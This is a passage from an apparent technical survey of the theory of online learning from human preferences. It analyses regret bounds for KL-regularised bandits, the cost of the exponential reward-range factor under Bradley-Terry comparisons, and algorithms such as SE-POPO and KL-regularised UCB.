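These analyses include the KL penalty in the objective but make little use of it when bounding the shortfall. Like the classical proof for UCB, each bounds the shortfall by the error in the estimated rewards. That error is of order 1/√n after n informative comparisons, so reaching a shortfall of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. Cen and colleagues describe their √T regret as matching that of UCB with scalar rewards. Zhang, Yu and colleagues use the proof technique of Xie and colleagues to derive a 1/ε² rate for a theoretical version of SELM.

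XPO's bound holds for any η, so Xie and colleagues also apply it to plain reward by letting the penalty fade as T grows. But because the bound is equally good without a penalty, it cannot show any benefit from having one. The exact shortfall of a policy π_t is (1/η) KL(π_t‖π*), which can be far smaller than the error in the rewards when the two policies are close. Xie and colleagues remarked in passing that tighter bounds should be possible when the penalty is strong, and later work used the exact expression to obtain a faster rate.

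## How much a comparison reveals when rewards differ widely

XPO's bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range R_max, the largest difference between the true rewards of two actions. This factor comes from the comparisons rather than the KL penalty. As in the preference-to-reward interface, when one action wins almost every comparison, the results are weak evidence of how much better it is.

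### One comparison and two scores

Suppose two replies differ in reward by Δ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better one wins with probability p = σ(Δ). Statisticians measure what an observation contributes to an estimate by its Fisher information. Information from independent observations adds up, and the variance of a good estimate is roughly one divided by the total. For a binary outcome, the information about Δ is the squared slope of p, as a function of Δ, divided by p(1 − p). The slope of the logistic function is itself p(1 − p), which leaves

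information per comparison = σ′(Δ) = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)).

A learner with scores can subtract one reply's score from the other's. If each score has noise of variance 1, the difference has variance 2 whatever the gap Δ, so each scored pair provides information of 0.5. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5, or a variance of 0.25, requires total information of 4. The learner can get this from 8 scored pairs or from 4/σ′(Δ) comparisons.

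| Gap Δ | Better reply wins | Information per comparison | Scored pairs needed | Comparisons needed | Break-even noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 8 | 16 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 8 | 38 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 8 | 600 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 8 | 88,000 | 105 |

The values in the table are calculated from the two noise models, not from an experiment. The last column gives the standard deviation a single score would need for scoring both replies to be only as informative as comparing them once. When the gap is large, nearly all the information from comparisons comes from upsets, in which the worse reply wins. The learner needs about four upsets, and at a gap of 10 one happens about once in 22,000 comparisons.

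When two replies differ widely in reward, a single comparison will usually identify the better one. But the learner needs many comparisons to rank two good replies by their results against a third, poor one. Suppose replies A, B and C have rewards of 6, 5 and 0. A beats C 99.75% of the time and B beats C 99.33% of the time. To estimate the gap between A and B with a standard error of 0.5, the learner needs about 20 comparisons if it compares A with B directly, but about 4,400 if it compares each of them with C (2,200 each).

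### How the exponential factor enters the bounds

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the factor to one step in the usual proof. An optimistic learner's regret is at most the sum of its errors in estimated reward. The data, however, limit only its errors in predicted win probability. To convert one into the other, the proof divides by the slope of the logistic function:

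error in reward ≈ (error in win probability) / σ′(reward gap between the two replies).

In the worst case, the reward gap is R_max, and the division multiplies the error by about e^(R_max). The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of that factor. That square is about 23,000 at R_max = 5.

For a long time it was unclear whether such factors were unavoidable or only a weakness of the proofs. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) studied how accurately the rewards of d items can be estimated from n comparisons when every reward lies within B of zero. With the noise scale set to 1, its upper bound on the squared error is of order (e^B + e^(−B))⁴ d/n, while its lower bound is of order d/n, with no exponential factor. For online learning with language models, Xie and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could avoid exponential dependence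 on the reward range.

How much a comparison reveals depends on what the policy's reply is compared against. XPO always uses a reply from π_ref. As the policy improves, its replies beat those from π_ref by a wider margin, so each new comparison reveals less. Chen and colleagues argue that a learner that compares this way will struggle to find the best reply, because its replies win whether they are excellent or only fairly good.

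### SE-POPO

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO (self-exploring preference-incentive online preference optimisation), changes both the bonus and the opponent. It divides training into intervals and keeps the opponent fixed within each one, starting with π_ref. In each round, the current policy writes one reply, the opponent writes the other, and an annotator picks the winner. At the end of the interval, the algorithm picks one of that interval's policies at random to be the next opponent.

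Within an interval, the learner chooses the policy that maximises the DPO log-likelihood plus α times its own predicted chance of beating the opponent. The bonuses in XPO, VPO and SELM keep growing as the predicted value rises, but a bonus on win probability levels off. Once the learner predicts a 99% chance of winning, predicting a still higher reward adds almost nothing to the bonus. This suits preference feedback, because comparisons with that opponent could hardly test the higher prediction.

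The analysis first bounds the preference regret. If a* is the best reply, a_t the learner's reply and b the opponent's, this is the sum over rounds of the average value of

P(a* beats b) − P(a_t beats b).

With d features, the regret over T rounds has a term of order √(dT log M), up to logarithms in T, where M is the number of candidate reward functions. It also has a term equal to T/η times the KL divergence from π_ref of the policy that maximises plain reward. This second term stays small only if η grows faster than √T. The guarantee therefore concerns plain reward, with a KL penalty that shrinks as training gets longer.

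A lemma then converts preference regret into reward regret. If the learner's reply is at most 1 better than the opponent's, then

R*(a*) − R*(a_t) ≤ 20 R_max × ( P(a* beats b) − P(a_t beats b) ).

The conversion introduces a factor of 20 R_max instead of e^(R_max). Without the condition, the inequality can fail. Suppose R_max = 10, and the opponent's reply has a reward of 0, the learner's reply 9 and the best reply 10. The learner's reply is 1 worse than the best, but their chances of beating the opponent differ by only 0.00008, so the inequality fails.

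The intervals bring the opponent close enough to the best reply, a*, for the lemma to apply. While the opponent is far below a*, a* beats it almost every time, so a policy with low preference regret must beat it most of the time. A reply that wins 90% of its comparisons with the opponent has a reward about 2.2 higher. Each interval therefore improves the opponent by at least a constant amount, and the proof needs about R_max intervals. A single long interval against π_ref could still take exponentially many rounds.

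In total, SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best after on the order of

d R_max⁷ log M / ε²

comparisons. R_max⁷ is still a steep price. Ignoring constants, it is 78,000 at R_max = 5, which is more than e^(2R_max), and 10 million at R_max = 10, which is about a fiftieth of it. The features also have a different meaning here from the one in linear bandits. Chen and colleagues assume that the win probability of a pair is linear in d features, whereas most analyses assume that the reward is. A reward that is linear in a few features generally gives win probabilities that are not linear in the same features, so d may be much larger. They also give an extension to nonlinear classes. DEPO assumes linear rewards instead, and its bound keeps the exponential factor.

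### What the experiments measured

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-SFT for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model choosing the winners. The version they trained evaluates the bonus only on the opponent's replies, because sampling new replies during each update was too slow. The bonus rewards the policy for giving those replies low probability, much as XPO's term does for replies from π_ref. The table shows percentage win rates against the starting model. The reward model used in training also judged the first four columns of results, while AlpacaEval 2 used a different judge.

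| Method | Held-out prompts: win rate | Average reward | AlpacaEval prompts: win rate | Average reward | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.4 | −2.33 | 91.3 | −0.02 | 36.1 |
| XPO | 73.0 | −2.09 | 91.8 | 0.60 | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3 | −2.03 | 92.4 | 0.61 | 40.1 |

SE-POPO came first in every column, but its lead over DPO on held-out prompts was one point. Zhang and colleagues report nearly the same averages for the same three methods and prompts, with error ranges of 0.5 to 0.7, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that SE-POPO is better. On nine academic benchmarks, SE-POPO was best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two. SE-POPO's replies were about 4% longer than DPO's, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the bonus.

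A test that varies only the opponent gives clearer evidence. Using plain DPO, Chen and colleagues compared drawing both replies from the latest policy with drawing one from π_ref. After three rounds, the win rates were close, at 91.2% and 89.4%, but the average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63. (The printed table swaps these two averages, which contradicts the main results.) The win rate shows little of this difference because it is also based on comparisons with a weak, fixed opponent. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with DEPO and found average rewards of 0.21 and −2.63.

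These results support using a stronger opponent, but they do not test the polynomial bound. Testing it would require varying the reward range and measuring how many comparisons each method needs.

### Li and Yan's two counterexamples

In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) used two examples to prove that two common ways of choosing the pair do suffer from the exponential dependence on the reward range. Both examples have three actions and no prompts, with rewards known to lie between 0 and r_max.

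In the first example, VPO draws both replies from the current policy but measures optimism relative to a fixed calibration policy. Action 0 has reward 1 and the other two actions have reward 0. The calibration policy usually takes action 0, while π_ref takes all three equally often. If the first round misses action 0, the bonus pushes the estimated rewards of the other two as high as possible relative to action 0's. The learner then almost always compares actions 1 and 2 with each other, which provides no information about action 0. With probability at least 0.16, every policy after the first falls short by at least 1/2 until about round e^(η r_max)/2, which is about 11,000 when η r_max = 10. Li and Yan note that InstructGPT's best penalty strength was around 0.01 to 0.02, or η between 50 and 100. At those values and r_max = 1, the failure could last longer than any possible training run.

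Drawing the second reply from π_ref, as XPO does, avoids that problem but fails in the other example. Here the rewards are 0, r_max and r_max − 2, and π_ref takes each of the two good actions with probability only 1/κ. Both good actions beat the poor one nearly every time, so the learner estimates the highest possible reward for both and takes them equally often. With a weak penalty, it loses almost 1 per round. A direct comparison would favour the better action 88% of the time, but the learner rarely makes one. With probability at least 1/64, the failure lasts until round κ or e^(r_max)/2, whichever comes first. The result therefore shows an exponential delay only if π_ref almost never takes a good action. If π_ref took each good action one time in a hundred, the result would cover only the first hundred rounds.

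Li and Yan's remedy is to update the opponent as the learner changes. In each round, they compare an action from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They then choose the next reward estimate based on how well it fits the comparisons, plus a bonus for how much improvement over the current policy it predicts. The bonus favours actions whose advantage over the current policy is uncertain, and the next comparison tests that advantage.

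With A actions and no penalty, regret is of order (A^(3/2) r_max^(3/2) + A² r_max) √T, up to logarithms. With a penalty, the bound depends on how well π_ref agrees with human preferences. Li and Yan assume that whenever one action is much better than another, π_ref takes it at least 1/κ times as often. The regret then grows like

κ^(1/η) T^((1+η)/(1+2η)),

times a polynomial in A, r_max and log T, plus a term that does not grow with T beyond logarithms. The exponent is 2/3 at η = 1 and 0.55 at η = 5, and it approaches 1/2 as the penalty fades. After a million rounds these powers of T are 10,000, about 1,900 and 1,000. A poor reference policy does limited damage when the penalty is weak: with κ = 10,000 and η = 5, the factor κ^(1/η) is only 6.3.

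The slower rate under a strong penalty is surprising, since a strong penalty leaves the learner less to decide. Li and Yan conjecture, but have not proved, that it is unavoidable for a bound without an exponential factor. Their more general bound also gives regret of order √T at any penalty strength, but with a factor exponential in the reward gaps, so the slower rate matters only when the gaps are large. The results cover separate actions without prompts, and the paper has no experiments. A bound that grows like A² is too large to be useful when the actions are all the replies a language model can write.

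### When human scores are worse

The calculation at the start of this section assumes that every score is the true reward plus independent noise of known size. Human scores may not fit this assumption, because some people mark generously and others harshly, and one person's standards can change over time.

Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task, and had each person either give numbers or compare items in pairs. To measure errors the same way, the researchers turned the numeric answers into choices by checking which of two numbers was larger. People who compared distances between cities were wrong 17% of the time, against 46% for those who estimated the distances. The error rates were 6% and 18% for the areas of circles, and 40% and 46% for spelling mistakes in a text. Comparisons had the lower error rate in all seven tasks.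 They also took less time, but people who made them had to give only about half as many answers.

A comparison carries less information than a score, and a lower error rate does not always make up for that. Shah and colleagues also estimated the underlying quantities from the answers of five people at a time. Comparisons gave a much lower squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat lower one for the pitch of sounds (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where the error rates had been similar, scores did very slightly better (0.350 against 0.358). They advise collecting a few answers of each kind on items with known values and measuring the noise before choosing between the two.

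Bias in ratings can harm learning more than noise does. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, model a rating whose average is a distorted version of the true reward. The distortion preserves the order of the rewards but can change the distances between them. Their analysis is offline, so the learner does not explore. If the average rating is the square of the true reward, two actions with rewards of 0 and 0.1 have average ratings of 0 and 0.01. With noise of constant size, detecting a gap of ε near zero then takes about 1/ε⁴ ratings. This matches the paper's rate, in which the loss after n ratings shrinks only like n^(−1/4) even if the data cover every action. In the paper's own example, however, the noise shrinks along with the reward, which should make low rewards easier to distinguish than this rate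 implies. If the data cover only the best policy's actions, the loss may never fall to zero unless the learner knows the shape of the noise.

With n unbiased comparisons, the loss is of order n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reaching a loss of 0.1 takes about 100 comparisons, compared with 10,000 ratings. But the constants matter, because the bound for comparisons contains the factor exp(R√(SA)), where S is the number of contexts, A is the number of actions and R is the maximum reward. With R = 1 and SA = 100, this factor multiplies the bound by about 22,000.

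The advantage also depends on assuming that only ratings are biased. When Ji and colleagues repeated the analysis for two actions with the same distortion in both kinds of feedback, the number of ratings needed was less than 0.25 s² times the number of comparisons, where s² is the variance of the rating noise. With unit noise, ratings need less than a quarter as much data. They infer from the practical success of preference training that human comparisons are probably less biased than human ratings. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, and other differences between the methods could also explain the success.

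### Why many theorems do not show the cost

Many bounds for learning from comparisons have no factor for the reward range because they assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The gap between two rewards is then at most 1, so σ′ is at least 0.197 and the learner needs at most 27% more comparisons than at a gap of zero. With this scale, Wang and colleagues obtain regret bounds of the same order for scores and comparisons, and the bound for comparisons in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* has no separate term for R_max. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) limits each step's reward to between 0 and 1, but the total over H steps can reach H. Its analysis keeps separate constants for how hard it is to estimate rewards from preferences.

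When feedback is a numerical score, the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the problem, because dividing all rewards by ten also divides the noise by ten. The Bradley-Terry model, however, fixes the unit of reward, so dividing the rewards by ten changes the choices it predicts. Under this model, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reply beats another more than 73% of the time. That may be realistic for two competent explanations of opportunity cost, but not for a right and a wrong answer to a sum. If annotators choose the right answer 99% of the time, the reward gap is 4.6, and each comparison carries about one twenty-fifth of the information it would carry at a gap of zero.

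## Why a KL penalty lowers regret from order √T to order log T

The guarantees for penalised learning described so far are no better than those for plain reward. Regret grows like √T or faster, and finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of 1/ε² trials. With scalar rewards, the KL penalty can reduce regret to order log T and the number of trials to order 1/ε. Proving this requires calculating exactly how much a learner loses when its reward estimate is slightly wrong.

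### What a small error costs

Suppose a learner has an estimate R of the true reward R* and uses π_R, the exponential policy that would be best if R were true. By the formula derived at the start, its loss in value is

J(π*) − J(π_R) = (1/η) KL(π_R‖π*),

averaged over contexts. To relate this to the error f = R − R*, note that π_R is π* with each action's probability multiplied by e^(ηf) and then rescaled. Putting that into the KL divergence gives

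loss = E_{π_R}[f] − (1/η) log E_{π*}[e^(ηf)].

When ηf is small, the first term is approximately the mean of f under π* plus η times its variance. The second is approximately the same mean plus η/2 times the variance. The means cancel, which leaves

loss ≈ (η/2) Var_{π*}(R − R*).

The loss depends on the variance of the error because an error that is the same for every action does not change the policy. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) proves, without approximation, that if the errors of any two actions differ by at most 1/η, the loss is at most 0.72η times the variance of the error under π_R.

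If π_ref gives two replies equally often, their true reward gap is 1, and η = 1, then the best policy gives the better reply 73% of the time. If the learner misjudges the gap by 0.1, the variance of the error under this policy is 0.73 × 0.27 × 0.1², or about 0.002, and the loss is about 0.001. Halving the error to 0.05 reduces the loss to a quarter, about 0.00025.

Without a penalty, the learner always takes the reply with the higher estimated reward, so its policy changes abruptly when the estimates cross. An error of 0.1 in the estimated gap between two replies causes no loss if the true gap is 1, but if the true gap is 0.09, the learner can choose the worse reply and lose 0.09 in every round. The worst-case loss is therefore proportional to the error. With the penalty and η = 1, replies that differ by 0.09 have nearly equal probabilities under both the best policy and the learner's, and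 the same error causes a loss of only about 0.00125 per round.

This difference changes how fast total regret grows. The error in an estimated reward shrinks roughly like 1/√n after n trials. Summing 1/√n for n from 1 to 10,000 gives about 198, while summing its square, 1/n, gives about 9.8. Over T rounds, the first sum grows like √T and the second like log T.

But the calculation assumes that the learner keeps collecting data on the actions where its errors matter. The variance in the formula is an average over π*, which the learner does not know, while the learner's data come from the policies it has used.

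### Fast rates with and without coverage

The first 1/ε rate of this kind was for a problem with no rewards. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) studied a learner that explores an unknown Markov decision process to make its own trajectories as unpredictable as possible. The problem has the same mathematical form as reward learning with a KL penalty. The randomness of the learner's actions plays the role of a KL penalty toward a uniform reference policy, and the randomness of the transitions plays the role of the reward. The learner is judged only on its final policy, not on losses during learning.

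Their algorithm has two phases. For each state and step, it first trains a policy that reaches that state at that step. It then mixes these policies, uses the mixture to collect trajectories, estimates the transition probabilities, and solves the regularised problem as if the estimates were exact. The loss of the resulting policy π̂ is at most

(1/2) E_{π̂}[ Σ_h max_a (Q̂_h(s_h, a) − Q*_h(s_h, a))² ],

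where Q̂ and Q* are the estimated and true values of taking an action in a state. Because the errors are squared, a loss of 0.01 requires values accurate only to about 0.1. Estimating values to within √ε takes on the order of 1/ε samples.

Tiapkin and colleagues also extended the result to problems with rewards. With S states, A actions and H steps, their algorithm needs on the order of ηH⁸S⁴A/ε episodes, against H³SA/ε² for the best possible algorithm without a penalty. With H = 10, S = 20 and η = 1, the first bound is smaller only when ε is below about 10⁻⁹. In 2024 they reduced their bound to ηH⁵S²A/ε, which raises that threshold to 0.0005.

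For contextual bandits, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, obtained the 1/ε rate with a simple method in two stages:

1. Draw m actions from π_ref, observe their rewards, fit a reward function, and compute its exponential policy.
2. Draw n more actions from this policy, refit the reward function to all the data, and return the new exponential policy.

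With N candidate reward functions and a constant reward scale, the method needs m of order η²D² log N and n of order (η/ε) log N. The coverage coefficient D² measures how well data from π_ref distinguishes the candidates. It is the largest ratio of two candidates' squared difference at a single action to their average squared difference under π_ref.

The first stage makes the reward estimate accurate to within 1/η at every action. The second-stage policy then gives every action a probability within a constant factor of its probability under the best policy, so the second stage collects data on the actions where errors in the estimate matter. With η = 5, D² = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the first stage takes about 25,000 trials and the second about 500, ignoring constants and log N.

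This requirement on π_ref is severe. If two candidates can differ at only one action, D² is at least one divided by that action's probability under π_ref. A reply with probability one in a million then makes the first stage 25 million trials long, even though a best policy with η = 5 would give that reply less than once in 6,000 rounds.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order

min( η/ε, 1/ε² ) × log N

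for η above 4 and ε below 1/256. The 1/ε rate is therefore the best possible when ε is smaller than 1/η. Both the upper and lower bounds extend to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, with an extra factor in the upper bound that is exponential in the size of the rewards.

In February 2025, Zhao and colleagues removed the coverage condition and bounded regret as well as sample complexity. Their algorithm uses optimism to decide which actions to test.

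### KL-regularised UCB

The algorithm starts with any policy that the penalty allows, such as π_ref, and repeats the following steps.

1. Observe a context x_t, draw an action a_t from the current policy π_t, and observe its reward r_t.
2. Find the candidate R̂_t with the smallest total squared error on all rewards so far.
3. Keep the candidates whose total squared difference from R̂_t on the past data, plus a constant λ, is at most β².
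4. Compute the bonus b_t(x, a) = min{1, β U_t(x, a)}, where U_t is the uncertainty measure behind the eluder dimension, computed over the remaining candidates.
5. Set the next policy to π_{t+1}(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x) exp( η [ R̂_t(x, a) + b_t(x, a) ] ).

If β² is of order log(NT), the true reward R* stays among the candidates with high probability. When it does, R* and R̂_t differ by at most β U_t at any action, by the definition of U_t, so the estimate plus the bonus is never below the true reward.

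The bonus here only raises an action's weight in a random draw, unlike in classical UCB. With η = 5, a bonus of 0.3 multiplies the weight by e^1.5, or about 4.5. An action that π_ref almost never takes may therefore remain nearly untested, but the best policy rarely takes it either, so a poor estimate of its reward adds little regret. The two-stage method, by contrast, needs an accurate reward estimate for every such action.

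The regret bound is of order

η d log(NT),

where d is the eluder dimension. (The theorem sets β itself, instead of β², to a multiple of log(NT), but this bound requires the smaller value.) An algorithm with this regret finds a policy within ε of the best after about (ηd log N)/ε rounds, up to logarithms in 1/ε. For linear rewards, d itself grows like log T, so the full bound contains log² T.

### The four steps of the proof

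Let R be the optimistic reward that determines the policy π_t, and let b be its bonus. When the confidence bound holds, R lies between R* and R* + 2b for every action.

**Keep the terms that earlier proofs dropped.** Write J_R for the penalised value that a policy would have if R were the true reward. The loss of π_t is the sum of three parts:

E_{π*}[R* − R] + E_{π_t}[R − R*] + ( J_R(π*) − J_R(π_t) ).

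The first part is at most zero because R is optimistic, and the third is at most zero because π_t is the best policy under R. Earlier analyses, including the 2023 work of Xiong and colleagues, dropped both of these parts and bounded the middle one by 2b. If R overstates the better reply's reward by 0.1 in the two-reply example and is right about the other, the three parts are about −0.073, 0.075 and −0.001. The exact total is about 0.00095, so the middle part alone is nearly 80 times the true loss.

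**Express the exact loss as a squared error.** Consider the rewards R_λ = R* + λ(R − R*), which move from the truth to the optimistic estimate as λ goes from 0 to 1. The loss is zero at λ = 0, and it grows at a rate of ηλ times the variance of R − R* under the best policy for R_λ. By the mean value theorem, there is some λ between 0 and 1 for which

loss = ηλ Var_{π_{R_λ}}(R − R*) ≤ ηλ E_{π_{R_λ}}[ (R − R*)² ].

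The regret now depends on the squared error, but under a policy that the learner has never used. The learner therefore has no data from that policy to show whether the squared error is small.

**Use optimism to replace that policy with π_t.** Increasing λ shifts probability towards the actions whose rewards R overstates most. Because R never understates a reward, these are also the actions with the largest squared errors. The expected squared error therefore rises with λ and is highest at λ = 1, where the policy is π_t. This gives

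loss ≤ η E_{π_t}[ (R − R*)² ].

The policy on the right collects the next observation, so the learner is likely to test an action with an uncertain reward whenever the bound on the loss is large.

This argument fails if R can be too low. Suppose η = 5 and the learner estimates a reward of 0.9 as 0.2. It then gives that reply a weight about 33 times too small, so the squared error is large where the learner collects little data. Wang and colleagues handle such errors without a bonus by bounding the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, but this introduces a factor of e^(2η).

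Since R − R* is at most 2b, total regret is at most 4η times the sum of the expected squared bonuses. Each squared bonus is at most β² U_t². The eluder dimension limits the sum of the capped squares U_t² to d, and multiplying by β² adds the factor log(NT). The classical proof gives √T because it sums the bonuses instead of their squares.

The proof also assumes that the candidate set contains the true reward. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that some candidate is within ζ of the true reward at every action. Its algorithm enlarges the bonus to cover this error, which requires knowing ζ in advance. Its regret bounds have an additional term for the error and reduce to those of Zhao and colleagues when ζ is zero.

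We can use the variance formula to estimate the regret from a small permanent error. If the learner used the closest candidate in every round, its regret would be at most about ηζ²/2 per round. With η = 5 and ζ = 0.05, that is about 63 over 10,000 rounds. Without a penalty, overstating one action's reward by 0.05 and understating another's by the same amount could add 0.1 to the regret per round, or 1,000 in total.

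### Problems with several steps

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to Markov decision processes in an algorithm called KL-LSVI-UCB. Like LSVI-UCB, it works backwards from the last step and uses regression plus a bonus to get an optimistic value Q̂_h for each state and action. It differs in how it computes the value of a state:

V̂_h(s) = (1/η) log E_{a∼π_ref}[ e^(ηQ̂_h(s, a)) ].

If Q̂_h is correct, this is the highest penalised value the learner can achieve. The ordinary algorithm would use the maximum of Q̂_h over actions instead. In the next episode, the learner draws each action with probability proportional to π_ref(a|s) e^(ηQ̂_h(s, a)).

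The proof compares a series of hybrid policies. Hybrid h follows the learner's policy for the first h steps and the best policy afterwards, so hybrid 0 is the best policy and hybrid H is the learner's. Two neighbouring hybrids differ at only one step. The loss between them is therefore a bandit loss at that step, and the optimism argument bounds it by η times the expected squared error of Q̂. That error can accumulate over all the remaining steps. The square of a sum of up to H errors is at most H times the sum of their squares, and adding the bounds for all H steps contributes another factor of H. The regret is of order

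η H² d log(NTH),

where d is the sum of the eluder dimensions for the separate steps and N also counts the possible value and bonus functions.

The bound assumes that the total value of an episode lies between 0 and 1. If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, values can reach H over H steps, and squared errors can be up to H² times as large. The candidate functions must also satisfy Bellman completeness, a strong condition which requires the candidate set for each step to contain the exact value function implied by any candidate for the next step.

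Liu shows that part of this cost of planning ahead is avoidable, at least when the learner does not have to explore. The learner in that analysis knows the rewards and can request a random next state for any state and action, without first having to reach that state. The process has no fixed end. Each reward counts for γ times as much as one a step earlier, so roughly H = 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. With K state-action pairs, the number of samples needed is of order

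K H³ / ( ε max{ε, 1/η} ),

up to logarithms and a smaller term of order KH. A matching lower bound covers most of the range of ε. For ε below 1/η, the penalty therefore changes 1/ε² into η/ε without raising the power of H. Earlier proofs for this setting had H⁵.

Bounding each state's squared error separately and adding over H steps gives H⁴. Liu reduces this to H³ by bounding the errors together, using an equation they all satisfy that links the value of a state to the values of its successors. The H³ remains because a trajectory can return to a state many times, and the same estimation error affects its value each time. In simulations on a small problem with such loops, the loss multiplied by the number of samples grew like H^3.02 as H rose from 20 to 320. Replacing the loops with chains of distinct states reduced the exponent of the corresponding theoretical constant from 3.07 to 2.06.

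No one has yet determined how the number of trials must depend on H in the online problem, where the learner can sample a state only by reaching it.

### When the penalty is too weak to help

The logarithmic bound is proportional to η, so it becomes useless as the penalty fades. For K separate actions without contexts, Ji and colleagues determined almost exactly where this happens. In March 2026, they proved that KL-regularised UCB has regret of at most the following order, ignoring logarithms of K and of the error probability:

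| Penalty | Upper bound | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| η ≤ √(T/K) | ηK log² T | ηK log( T/(η²K) ) |
| η ≥ √(T/K) | √(KT log T) | √(KT) |

For a fixed η and a large T, the first lower bound grows like ηK log T, so the factor K is unavoidable. Applying the general bound of Zhao and colleagues to this problem would give a factor of K² instead, for a total of ηK² log² T. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of log T, which Ji and colleagues conjecture comes from requiring the guarantee to hold with high probability in every round.

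If the learner takes all K actions about equally often, its error for each action after t rounds is about √(K/t). The loss is quadratic in the error only when the error is small compared with 1/η, which requires t to exceed η²K. Before that, the learner loses about as much as it would without the KL penalty.

With T = 10,000 and K = 16, the boundary is at η = √625 = 25, where ηK and √(KT) both equal 400. At η = 5, ηK is only 80, but the logarithmic factor raises the upper bound ηK log² T to about 6,800. The bound √(KT log T), which also follows from the ordinary UCB argument at this η, is about 1,200. Ignoring constants, the logarithmic bound becomes smaller only after about a million rounds. The lower bound at T = 10,000 is about 260.

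The two regimes also follow from the cost of not knowing which of two actions is better. Suppose π_ref takes both equally often and one has a reward higher by Δ. If the learner has no evidence about which it is, the safest policy gives each a probability of 1/2. Its loss is then

(1/η) log cosh(ηΔ/2),

an expression that Liu uses in the lower bound. For small ηΔ this is about ηΔ²/8, and for large ηΔ it approaches Δ/2, the loss without a penalty. With Δ = 0.1, the loss is 0.00125 at η = 1 and 0.043 at η = 100, against 0.05 with no penalty at all.

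The lower bound for K actions needs a different construction from the classical one, in which a single action is slightly better than the rest. Under a strong penalty with a uniform π_ref, the best policy gives every action probability about 1/K. A mistake about one action therefore adds only about ηΔ²/K to the regret, which is too little to produce the factor K. Ji and colleagues instead give half the actions rewards of either 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ each, so the learner has to classify all of them. With Δ near √(K/t), any algorithm still misclassifies a constant fraction of them after t rounds and incurs regret of about ηK/t in that round. Summing this from round η²K to round T gives the logarithm.

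However, the hardest Δ changes with t, and a valid lower bound needs a single set of problems that is hard in every round. The proof therefore spreads the possible rewards evenly over a fixed interval, which contains pairs of problems at every relevant distance.

The upper bound depends on the squared bonus of each action, which is proportional to one divided by the number of times the learner has taken it. Along the actions actually taken, these terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for each of the K actions, and add up to about K log T. The regret bound instead uses the total of the averages over the learner's policy, X, which can differ from this sum by chance. A standard concentration inequality allows a difference of order √T, which would cancel the improvement. Ji and colleagues show that the variance of the difference is at most X. Up to logarithms, X is therefore at most K log T plus √X,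 so X is of order K log T.

They also ran simulations with four actions and a uniform π_ref for a million rounds. For each value of η, they varied the gap between rewards and recorded the highest regret at each time. Without a penalty, this worst-case regret grew like √t after the first hundred rounds. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, especially for smaller η. This agrees with the rule t ≈ η²K, under which the change occurs at about 100 rounds for η = 5 and 40,000 for η = 100.

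Zhao and colleagues suggest that fast rates may help explain why language models improve with so little preference data. They cite a 52-billion-parameter version of Claude and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which improved substantially with tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. The theory only weakly supports this explanation. If a reward function has 100 unknown parameters and unit noise, its typical error after t trials is about √(100/t). At η = 50, the low end of InstructGPT's range, this error falls below 1/η only after about 250,000 trials. The quality of the starting model may explain much of the efficiency instead.

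### Penalised regret and ordinary regret

A learner can have logarithmic KL-regularised regret and still have large ordinary regret, because the best policy under the penalty, π*, keeps giving worse replies some of the time. In the two-reply example with η = 1, a learner that used π* for 10,000 rounds would have zero KL-regularised regret but ordinary regret of about 2,700.

Raising η reduces this loss but makes learning slower. If π_ref takes K actions equally often, always taking the best action incurs a penalty of (log K)/η. The penalised optimum is therefore at most (log K)/η below the highest reward, and since a policy's reward is never less than its penalised value,

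ordinary regret ≤ KL-regularised regret + T (log K)/η.

Suppose the KL-regularised regret is ηK, ignoring logarithms in T. The right-hand side then has its minimum, 2√(KT log K), at η = √(T log K / K). With T = 10,000 and K = 16, this η is about 42, beyond the boundary of 25. The best η for ordinary regret therefore lies where the logarithmic bound no longer helps. The total is again of order √(KT), up to logarithms, so the fast rate does not contradict the classical lower bound.

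The same trade-off appears in multi-step problems. Tiapkin and colleagues note that an entropy term of strength 1/η changes a policy's value by up to about H/η. Using it to find a policy within ε of the highest plain reward requires η of about H/ε, which turns their bound of order 1/ε into H⁹S⁴A/ε². (The printed remark gives a penalty strength of 1/(Hε), but its final bound requires ε/H.) Liu likewise recovers KH³/ε², the known rate without a penalty.

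Whether the faster rate is useful therefore depends on why the developer added the penalty. KL-regularised regret measures the right loss if the developer wants to keep the reference model's variety and skills and the penalty reflects how much they are worth. If the penalty is only a safeguard during training, the regret includes differences in probability that may not matter to the developer.

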